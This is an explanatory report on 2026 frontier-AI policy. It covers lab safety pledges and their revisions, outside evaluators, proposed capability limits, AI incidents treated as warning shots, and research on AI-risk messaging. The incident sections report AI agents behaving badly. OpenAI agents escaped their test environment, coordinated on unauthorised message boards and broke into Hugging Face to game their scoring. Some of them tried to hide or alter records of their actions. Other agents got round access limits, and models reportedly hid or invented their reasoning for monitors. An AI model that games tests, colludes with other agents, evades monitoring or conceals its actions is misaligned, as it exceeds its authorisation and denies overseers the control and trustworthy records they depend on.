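A commitment can help companies escape this dilemma if it is specific enough to break, if outsiders can check it, and if breaking it harms the company that made it. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

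OpenAI's pledge to give the team a fifth of its computing power was less specific than it sounded. OpenAI didn't publish how much computing power it had or say when the team would get its share, so it could have claimed to be on schedule for years. The pledge also covered only what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total.

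In May 2024 Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that the team had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. By then OpenAI had already broken up the team, less than a year after announcing it. The public learned about the shortfall from insiders, and OpenAI was embarrassed but faced no formal penalty.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

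Anthropic's pledge was more demanding. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. The company promised to pause if a model reached a level before the required safeguards were in place. Outsiders could read the conditions, although Anthropic judged whether a model had met them. Breaking the promise would have been awkward for a company that used its reputation for caution to recruit.

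Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the game above, this means pacing only when comfortably ahead. OpenAI is rarely far behind, so Anthropic would not have to pause when the temptation to race is greatest.

Anthropic's new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, several of which METR has reviewed. Outsiders can therefore learn more about the risks Anthropic sees in its models, but the company promises less about how it will respond to them.

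### Pauses without a pledge

Later that year both companies stopped some of their work anyway. In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepared its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent got round limits on its internet access, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

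Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Both companies paused after accidents, and both had selfish reasons to do so. A developer whose agents break into other companies can expect lawsuits and investigations, so racing had become more expensive. The pauses show that a leading company can stop for weeks without waiting for its rivals, but we can learn little from them about whether it would stop for a danger that had not yet caused it public embarrassment.

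Anthropic's delay in training its next model is better evidence of restraint. On 30 November, the company announced that it would start training in January instead of November, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the change, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

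Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how little Amodei was offering to slow down. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and he thought Amodei was now offering to slow to 85. If six more generations of models would take Anthropic to the danger point, as Häggström supposes, the waits would total 84 days. They would delay progress by less than that because researchers could keep using the previous model.

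### Revision or backsliding?

Anthropic can say in its defence that anyone who writes a pledge years in advance has to guess what will be dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compares studying these risks in such models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, a company that sticks to an outdated rule may use up its pause when there is little to learn, and may let a less careful developer take the lead. Anthropic at least changed its policy openly, whereas OpenAI never announced that Superalignment wouldn't get the computing power it had been promised.

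Critics who accuse Anthropic of backsliding argue that a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. If a company can rewrite its promise once rivals catch up, neither those rivals nor its own staff can rely on it. Anthropic already had strong rivals when it made the pledge in 2023, so competition was not a new circumstance. And although the company later chose to slow down several times, a rival deciding whether to slow its own development has no assurance that Anthropic will do so again.

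A company can more easily defend revising a promise if it said beforehand what would justify a revision, and if the new promise is as demanding as the old one. Anthropic's February revision may have been sensible, but it fails the second test because it replaced a duty to stop with weaker duties to plan and report. Amodei has since avoided the same problem by promising less. He describes the delay and the 14-day wait as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

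### Have the companies let evaluators in?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators continuous, "employee-like" access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman said OpenAI would adopt it too.

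Anthropic has largely done what it promised with one evaluator, METR. On 15 October it announced access for a six-member METR team, which can see roughly as much of its internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors can, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, so METR seems to have won some of these terms in negotiation.

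Anthropic's other evaluators have less access or less independence from the company. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, for its evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

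OpenAI has kept its promise only in part. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
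- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Unlike employees, OpenAI's evaluators mostly can't talk to staff who aren't on an approved list. If someone who isn't on the list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff at all and none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had fired, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that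 it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning the pledge. The terms are still better than earlier ones. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's evaluation of another model before publication. Under the new agreement, OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

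Altman's phrase "employee-like access" was too vague to settle whether OpenAI has broken its word, and it doesn't cover what a company must do if an evaluator finds a danger. In the game, evaluators raise the chance of detection, but the fine is still only the harm from bad publicity.

### The dispute over unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates, who said that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or invented a harmless account of it for human monitors. Some employees wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to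 stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. In the statements Mills quoted, neither spokesperson denied that the debate was happening.

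Two dozen sources make it likely that the disagreement is real, but we can't tell from them how many of the companies' thousands of employees share the fear, or how many of the sources had tested the models themselves. Some sources may have talked to a reporter to pressure colleagues in an argument they were losing.

Anthropic's reply points to a gap in many safety commitments, which take effect only when a company releases a model. A company that keeps its best model private gives up sales but can still use it to build the next one. Outsiders would then know less about what the model can do, and a rival who suspected this would have a reason to speed up. The 14-day wait applies to this kind of internal use, so it matters more than its length suggests.

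### A common limit

Two days before that report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers jointly commit not to train models beyond a certain capability until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* had reported in September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until such shared standards existed.

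Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the limit would set a minimum perplexity for every developer's models.

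Perplexity has a practical advantage, because an evaluator could measure it on a fixed set of texts without learning how the company built the model. But the companies would have to agree on the texts and keep them out of training data. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking or research without making it much better at predicting text, so developers would need the "other measurements" that Pachocki's proposal allows for.

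Pachocki's proposal is not yet specific enough for a developer to violate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted that he gave neither a first limit nor a date for it. Altman endorsed the idea, and Mowshowitz took it as an excellent sign that OpenAI had published figures on how its models' perplexity had changed over time. Amodei also wants capability thresholds that a developer may cross only if its safeguards have improved to match, and he hasn't given numbers either.

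Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should set its own pace. He points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Leading companies might well choose a limit that suits them. Antitrust law may also prevent them from agreeing on one, and Amodei has asked for limited exemptions for safety work. By the end of November he had concluded that self-regulation was not enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone, and that compliance should be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines.

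## Incidents as warnings

Most of the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 followed accidents. Many people who worry about AI had expected accidents to persuade others after arguments had failed to, and a few had hoped for one. John Sherman, formerly of the Center for AI Safety, said, "I hope this year we get a warning shot," according to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how disasters change what legislatures discuss. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is a standard example. A tanker hit a reef in Alaska and spilled 10 million gallons of crude oil, and a year later Congress passed a law that phased in double hulls for tankers (AI Impacts,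 *Examples of Warning Signs*, 2023).

A warning shot is an AI incident short of catastrophe that could lead people to act against a larger danger. An observer can recognise a focusing event on the day it happens, but calling an event a warning shot takes interpretation. The essayist Gwern Branwen made this objection in a comment that a reader reposted under *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025), writing that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Someone who already fears AI sees a narrow escape where others see a bug that engineers have since fixed.

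Critics can blame the result of a laboratory demonstration on how researchers set it up. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested four popular chatbots and found that each eventually gave information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the test, began planning hearings. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the auditors had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since made it safer, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026).

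Slow harm happens without a single event that everyone notices. If companies hire slightly fewer graduates each year because AI does the work, the monthly figures may never make headlines, even though the total loss may exceed that from any accident.

### When an incident changes policy

The Option Space compared several past crises and found that severity alone did not determine how governments responded. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that people also need to know beforehand what an event would mean. Taken together, their accounts suggest five conditions:

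1. People notice the incident.
2. They attribute it to AI while they are still paying attention.
3. They see it as a sign of something larger.
4. Someone has a proposal ready for decision-makers to adopt.
5. No rival reading of the incident outweighs the first.

The Option Space adds that, for an international agreement, the harm should cross borders, governments should have roughly aligned interests, and a trusted institution should already exist to bring them together.

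The accident at Three Mile Island met the five conditions within the United States but not the extra ones. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Pennsylvania plant partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left their homes. A film about a similar accident and its cover-up had opened 12 days earlier, so the news fitted a story many Americans already knew. The federal regulator reformed operator training and emergency planning, and the industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. Other governments sent observers and studied the findings but signed no treaty, because the United States could fix the problem by changing its own rules.

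Even the domestic effect is easy to overstate. The Option Space links the accident to a wave of reactor cancellations and a lack of new approvals until 2012. But AI Impacts points out that before the accident, companies had already cancelled many planned plants and safety regulation was tightening.

The thalidomide case shows that a near miss can produce a law. Doctors in Europe prescribed this sedative to pregnant women from the late 1950s, and thousands of babies were born with severe limb defects. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for more safety data and never approved the drug. In July 1962, Americans learned how close they had come. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, and his bill had stalled. By October, Congress had passed a version whose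 main new requirement was that companies prove new drugs were effective as well as safe. Legislators passed that requirement because it was already in the bill, even though it would not have kept thalidomide off the market, since the drug did work as a sedative.

The alarm over the ozone hole came from a measurement rather than an accident. Chemists had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. The slow loss of ozone became a single alarming discovery in 1985, when scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol to phase the chemicals out. By then the manufacturer DuPont had profitable substitutes and had dropped its opposition. Governments had also begun negotiating before the hole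 was reported. They signed the Vienna Convention, an earlier ozone treaty, two months before the scientists published, although AI Impacts counts it among the results of the discovery.

Two nuclear disasters show how much institutions and timing matter. Fallout from Chernobyl crossed Europe in April 1986, and within five months governments had agreed on two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency already employed nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was a member. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, which had the same top severity rating, governments adopted only a non-binding action plan.

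The second condition concerns what people believe, which may be wrong. Mad cow disease had little to do with genetically modified crops, but AI Impacts lists it among the events that turned Europeans against them in the late 1990s. By contrast, scientists still dispute whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory leak, and AI Impacts finds no significant change in policy on risky virus research. The Option Space, which calls its findings a rough map, picked well-known crises that people already discuss in connection with AI, so these cases can't show how much each condition contributes.

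### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, and had deliberately left some safeguards off. Agents got out of their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Hugging Face found the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

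The next month two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that some agents also looked for ways to alter or hide records of what they had done, although METR considered the falsification it found small-scale.

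These findings are somewhat reassuring because the agents were trying to get a good score, not power over anyone. But safety researchers have long predicted that a system pursuing a harmless goal would take harmful steps if those helped, and in this case hundreds of systems did so together, against their operator's intentions.

OpenAI's own account, published the same day, traced the behaviour back to May and called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Security specialists drew a narrower lesson, with IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stressing gaps in monitoring and warning signs the company had missed.

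OpenAI also limited what outsiders could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood to study only 7–13 July, though agents had used unauthorised message boards since May. The investigators couldn't question the unreleased model behind 95% of the attack activity, and they did not establish when OpenAI first knew what its agents were doing.

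### What followed

- 21 July: On the day of OpenAI's admission, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduces a bill to set up a framework for testing frontier models before release and a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents.
- 23 July: Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduce the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down.
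- 27 July: Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face and others found the Open Secure AI Alliance to share AI tools for defence.
- 28 July: Employees of leading labs publish their letter on pacing AI development.
- 30 July: Anthropic discloses that its own models have broken into three companies.
- August: OpenAI pauses some training. On 26 August it publishes its technical report, alongside METR and Redwood's.
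- 9 September: Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opens an investigation into OpenAI. The company asks Congress for mandatory national rules, including incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.
- 29 September: A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sues OpenAI in California. It seeks an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.
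- 30 September: Hawley's subcommittee holds a hearing on "rogue AI". Sam Altman declines to appear, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.
- 1 October: News breaks of a bill from Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators liable, in criminal and civil law, when AI agents hack. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it.
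- November: House members from both parties launch an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to assess the causes of future AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond, Lau and colleagues report.

By 4 December, members of Congress still had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In the five stages of uptake, the concern had reached the agenda of people who can decide but had not become federal law.

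The incident easily met the first two conditions. Officials heard about it within days, and OpenAI's admission left no doubt that AI agents had done it. Experts then met the third. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the Senate subcommittee, "These are our warning shots." Proposals were also ready, but they competed with one another, and people interpreted the event differently.

Hugging Face had contained the intrusion with the help of a Chinese model that anyone can download, and Nvidia and its allies argued that defenders needed more tools like it. Hawley treated the break-in partly as ordinary damage that the company should pay for. At Hawley's hearing, Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, warned that China would not pause if America did. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government would let rogue agents operate unchecked, given how severely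 it restricts the internet.

People can hold any of these positions and accept the facts. A senator can believe everything in the METR report and conclude that the country needs better cyber defences, stricter liability or faster progress than China.

The most prominent requirement of the Kill Switch Act, like that of the thalidomide law, may not address what went wrong. A company can shut down agents in time only if it notices what they are doing and chooses to act, so closer monitoring might have helped OpenAI more than a switch. The bill's sponsors could reply that they are preparing for a worse case, in which the company hesitates and the government needs clear authority to order a shutdown.

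### Why other incidents drew less attention

Anthropic's three breaches also happened during cybersecurity tests. The company attributed them to a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. Meta also reported a breach by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Yet Hugging Face remained the main example at the September hearing.

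One explanation is that the cases differed. By Anthropic's account, someone had left a connection open, whereas OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to contain them. An open connection seems easy to fix and is weaker evidence that people can't contain such systems. But Anthropic's models also broke into real companies that nobody had authorised them to attack, and the open connection explains how they reached the internet better than what they did there.

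OpenAI's case also came first and made a more dramatic story. The victim announced a break-in by an unknown intruder, and five days later OpenAI, one of the world's best-known companies, admitted responsibility. Outside investigators then provided details that reporters could repeat, such as hundreds of agents coordinating on a secret message board. Anthropic disclosed its breaches itself, all at once and with an explanation, nine days after OpenAI's admission. Journalists and senators may also have trusted Anthropic more. With so few incidents, we can't tell which of these differences mattered most.

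Another case drew little comment because a person directed the attack. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos told senators about an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, which failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He treated AI as one more tool for criminals, and sensibly asked for better information-sharing and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack. An attack on a city's water could endanger far more people than a break-in at a software platform without raising concern about loss of control.

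Other incidents may never become public. Senator Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that policymakers don't know how many there are. Reuters found that OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to communicate without permission. Outsiders can therefore compare only the cases that a victim, a journalist or a company chose to reveal.

### What the incident caused

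Some of what followed could not have happened without the break-in: METR's investigation at OpenAI in August, the nonprofit's lawsuit, and Hawley's inquiry.

The bills are harder to attribute to the incident. Warner introduced his on the day OpenAI confessed, so he can't have written it in response. Lieu and Moran did act in light of the confession, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, but they had only two days, which is little time to draft a bill from scratch. California's legislature had passed a shutdown requirement two years earlier, which the governor vetoed. The incident probably gave Lieu and Moran an occasion to propose an idea that already existed.

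The White House had also taken several steps on frontier AI before anyone outside OpenAI knew who had attacked Hugging Face. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and national security, and that month his administration restricted the release of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By 1 July it was reportedly in advanced talks with developers about voluntary standards. On 14 July it announced Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the order required for software flaws discovered by AI. Three days later Bloomberg reported that officials were considering an independent body to vet frontier models.

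Illinois and California began work on their AI laws before the attack. Illinois's governor had already signed a frontier AI law on 6 July. In September California's governor signed two bills on independent assessment and auditing of AI, which legislators had introduced in 2025. The incident may have made it harder for him to refuse to sign them.

A later federal proposal shows that a bill can follow an incident and be only loosely connected to it. In November Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. Reviewers would look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill is a response to the June order's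 voluntary approach. Its requirement is also tied to a model's release, but one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, as Nolan reported.

In early September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that people familiar with the talks said Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic had largely motivated the bill. If so, seven posts on X influenced those senators more than an attack by 700 agents did. But the two causes overlap, because METR's report had shaken Coxon himself, and his warning probably sounded more credible to senators who had spent the summer reading about escaped agents.

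Some policy moved the other way. The law firm Faegre Drinker's bulletin *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) noted that by 8 September the White House had scaled back Gold Eagle and secured a G20 agreement on light-touch AI regulation. Both steps would have been harder for the administration if the incident had settled the debate in Washington.

The break-in seems to have changed the focus of Congress's concern more than it created concern. Before July, officials were already planning to test models for dangerous skills. After the break-in, senators of both parties were also asking whether people could keep control of such systems. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) also notes this shift.

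### The case against waiting for an incident

Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, compares people who count on a future shock to the French generals who built the Maginot Line. They heard the warning about Germany, prepared for the wrong kind of attack and lost. He gives four reasons for doubt:

- The shock may not come. Good safeguards may prevent small harms until a determined group causes a large one, and near misses rarely make national headlines.
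- Investigators may trace a harm to AI only after attention has moved on. A cyberattack first looks like any other cyberattack.
- The first shock may concern a side issue such as deepfakes, and hand the debate to people who have never thought about loss of control.
- The first shock counts most. By the second, politicians have taken positions and laws are on the books.

The break-in at Hugging Face contradicts the first two claims, at least as general rules. No one was hurt, so it was close to a near miss, yet it still led to a Senate hearing. Attribution took five days, but OpenAI could recognise its own agents and might not have recognised a criminal using a copied model. The incident gave more support to Leicht's worry about area-specific remedies, since many people responded with plans for cyber defence.

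Three Mile Island partly answers his last point. After the accident, the American nuclear industry founded an inspection institute, which became the model for an international one after Chernobyl seven years later. An institution created after one accident can therefore be useful after the next. The new House caucus might play such a role if it acquires the expertise.

Elmore objects that a disaster isn't a warning until people understand it. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it concluded that this would minimise costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty update, and a relative suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest. She therefore wants campaigners to teach people a general view of the danger now, since nobody can predict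 which accident will come. She also finds it callous to hope for a disaster.

Experts can also weaken a warning by disagreeing over what it shows. Elmore recalls that before ChatGPT, safety researchers agreed that a model deceiving its makers about its goals would be reason to stop. When an Anthropic experiment showed something similar, they argued over whether it was the behaviour they had meant. Their caution was scientifically proper, but a politician watching the argument had no reason to act.

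Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make a more basic objection in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence capable of killing everyone would not make a mistake that let people stop it, so any survivable disaster will come from a much weaker system. Developers can then blame the disaster on that weakness and offer a smarter model as the solution. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that politicians sometimes use a crisis to pursue a goal that has little to do with it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government did so, although it was largely unconnected to the attackers. A minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, but only if people in government already wanted one.

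People who think warning shots help can accept that incidents don't change policy by themselves. Stefan Torges, replying to Elmore, pointed to research on "critical junctures", moments when a shock makes large policy changes possible. He thought ChatGPT had been one for AI, but conceded that little of the resulting activity lasted and that using such moments takes a lot of groundwork. So the two sides mostly disagree about how much to expect from incidents, and would give campaigners similar advice. The advice differs for someone who would postpone an unpopular proposal until after a disaster, because Leicht and Elmore both think she would be wasting the time she has.

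In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators of the July attack called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". More capable agents may be better at hiding what they do, so a period without known incidents could mean either that companies have fixed the problem or that they no longer notice it.

### A pandemic and a harmless intrusion

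Suppose terrorists use an AI system to help design a virus that kills a million people. Investigators identify the terrorists quickly but take two years to establish how much the AI system helped. Now suppose an AI agent breaks into a university's computers against its developer's instructions. It damages nothing, and the developer publishes a complete record of the agent's actions and written reasoning. Which event would raise more concern about loss of control?

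The pandemic would be far worse, and everyone would notice it. But the natural lesson would be that terrorists are dangerous. Governments would hunt for accomplices, stockpile vaccines and restrict laboratory supplies. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI companies to add that the world urgently needs better AI for pandemic defence. Even people who blamed the AI system would mostly see the attack as misuse, because the system had obeyed the wrong person.

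A hypothetical example with 100 legislators shows how the conditions combine. All of them notice the pandemic, but there is only a 30% chance that investigators establish the AI system's role while legislators are still paying attention. If they do, ten legislators see the pandemic as a sign that people may lose control of AI, which makes three on average. Only 30 legislators notice the intrusion, but the full record leaves them no doubt that an AI system carried it out, and half of them, or 15, see it as a sign of losing control. The pandemic would match this only if half of the legislators who learned of the AI system's role, rather than one in ten, drew the same conclusion.

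The sum ignores how strongly people feel. Three frightened committee chairs may achieve more than 15 mildly concerned backbenchers, and a pandemic frightens people far more than an intrusion does. Measures against misuse can also reduce the risk of losing control, because requiring models to pass safety tests before release may catch both dangers. So the pandemic might lead to more AI regulation but do less for the concern about losing control.

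Changing one detail can reverse the answer. If the record showed that the AI system had proposed the attack and recruited the terrorists, the pandemic would be extremely strong evidence of loss of control. If the university's intruder had left no public record, its developer could call the episode a technical fault, and few people would have grounds to disagree.

Whether an incident serves as a warning depends largely on who keeps the records and who may read them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, after the July attack, METR asked that investigators of such incidents be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. OpenAI's investigators had six days and could examine only one week of the events. Warner's bill would let companies decide whether to report an incident at all.

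## Which messages and messengers persuade

Senators who accepted the same facts about the break-in at Hugging Face drew different lessons from it. Campaigners try to influence such judgements through framing, or choosing which aspect of a problem to stress. For instance, they can present the break-in as a lapse in computer security or as a sign that people may lose control of AI.

Researchers test frames by showing people different messages and comparing their responses. When they report that a message "works", they may mean any of four things:

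- Belief: a person thinks the risk is real.
- Worry: the risk troubles her.
- Policy support: she favours a rule when someone asks her about it.
- Action: she signs a petition, writes to her representative or gives money.

A message can change what people believe about AI risk, how often they think about it, or which rules they support, without changing the other two. Someone may believe that AI could wipe out humanity but hardly ever think about it, or support a rule without believing in the danger it is meant to prevent. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that American focus groups backed six safety measures, including incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not participants worried about a future catastrophe.

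### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in detail against leading with extinction. They work for the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, the nonprofit Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

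Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also scored well, and did so most consistently from one message to the next. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, although they ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

Forcing people to choose between messages gives a clear ranking, but it doesn't measure how much any message persuades them, and the survey had no control group that was shown none. If the best message led 12 people in 100 to write to their representative and the worst led 11, respondents could still have ranked them the same way. With three messages per theme, one bad sentence can also lower a whole theme's score. Mental health scored poorly mainly because of a line about an AI therapist making its user doubt what was real.

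The ranking also relies on respondents' predictions of their own behaviour. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected that worry with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Worry about jobs may therefore lead to less action than the ranking implies.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why messages about extinction persuade poorly. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Psychologists have documented all three tendencies in other contexts, but the team says it has no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

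Randomised experiments can measure a message's effect. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* proposed such experiments in Britain and the United States. In the British trial, from March 2026, 3,467 adults read about various AI harms and the researchers measured their willingness to act. Extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harm scored 100 and job loss 58. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Trippenbach's team had not tested any environmental messages, so jobs ranked first only among the six themes it tested.

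### Evidence for talking about extinction

Warnings about extinction do better in studies that measure belief and give the audience time to listen. In March 2026 Harvard University hosted a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about Yudkowsky and Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

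The newcomers' response fits poorly with the theory that people push away thoughts of death, but people who do so are unlikely to attend an event about a book with that title. The attendees were already unusually alarmed, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The survey also had no comparison group and did not test whether anyone acted differently a month later.

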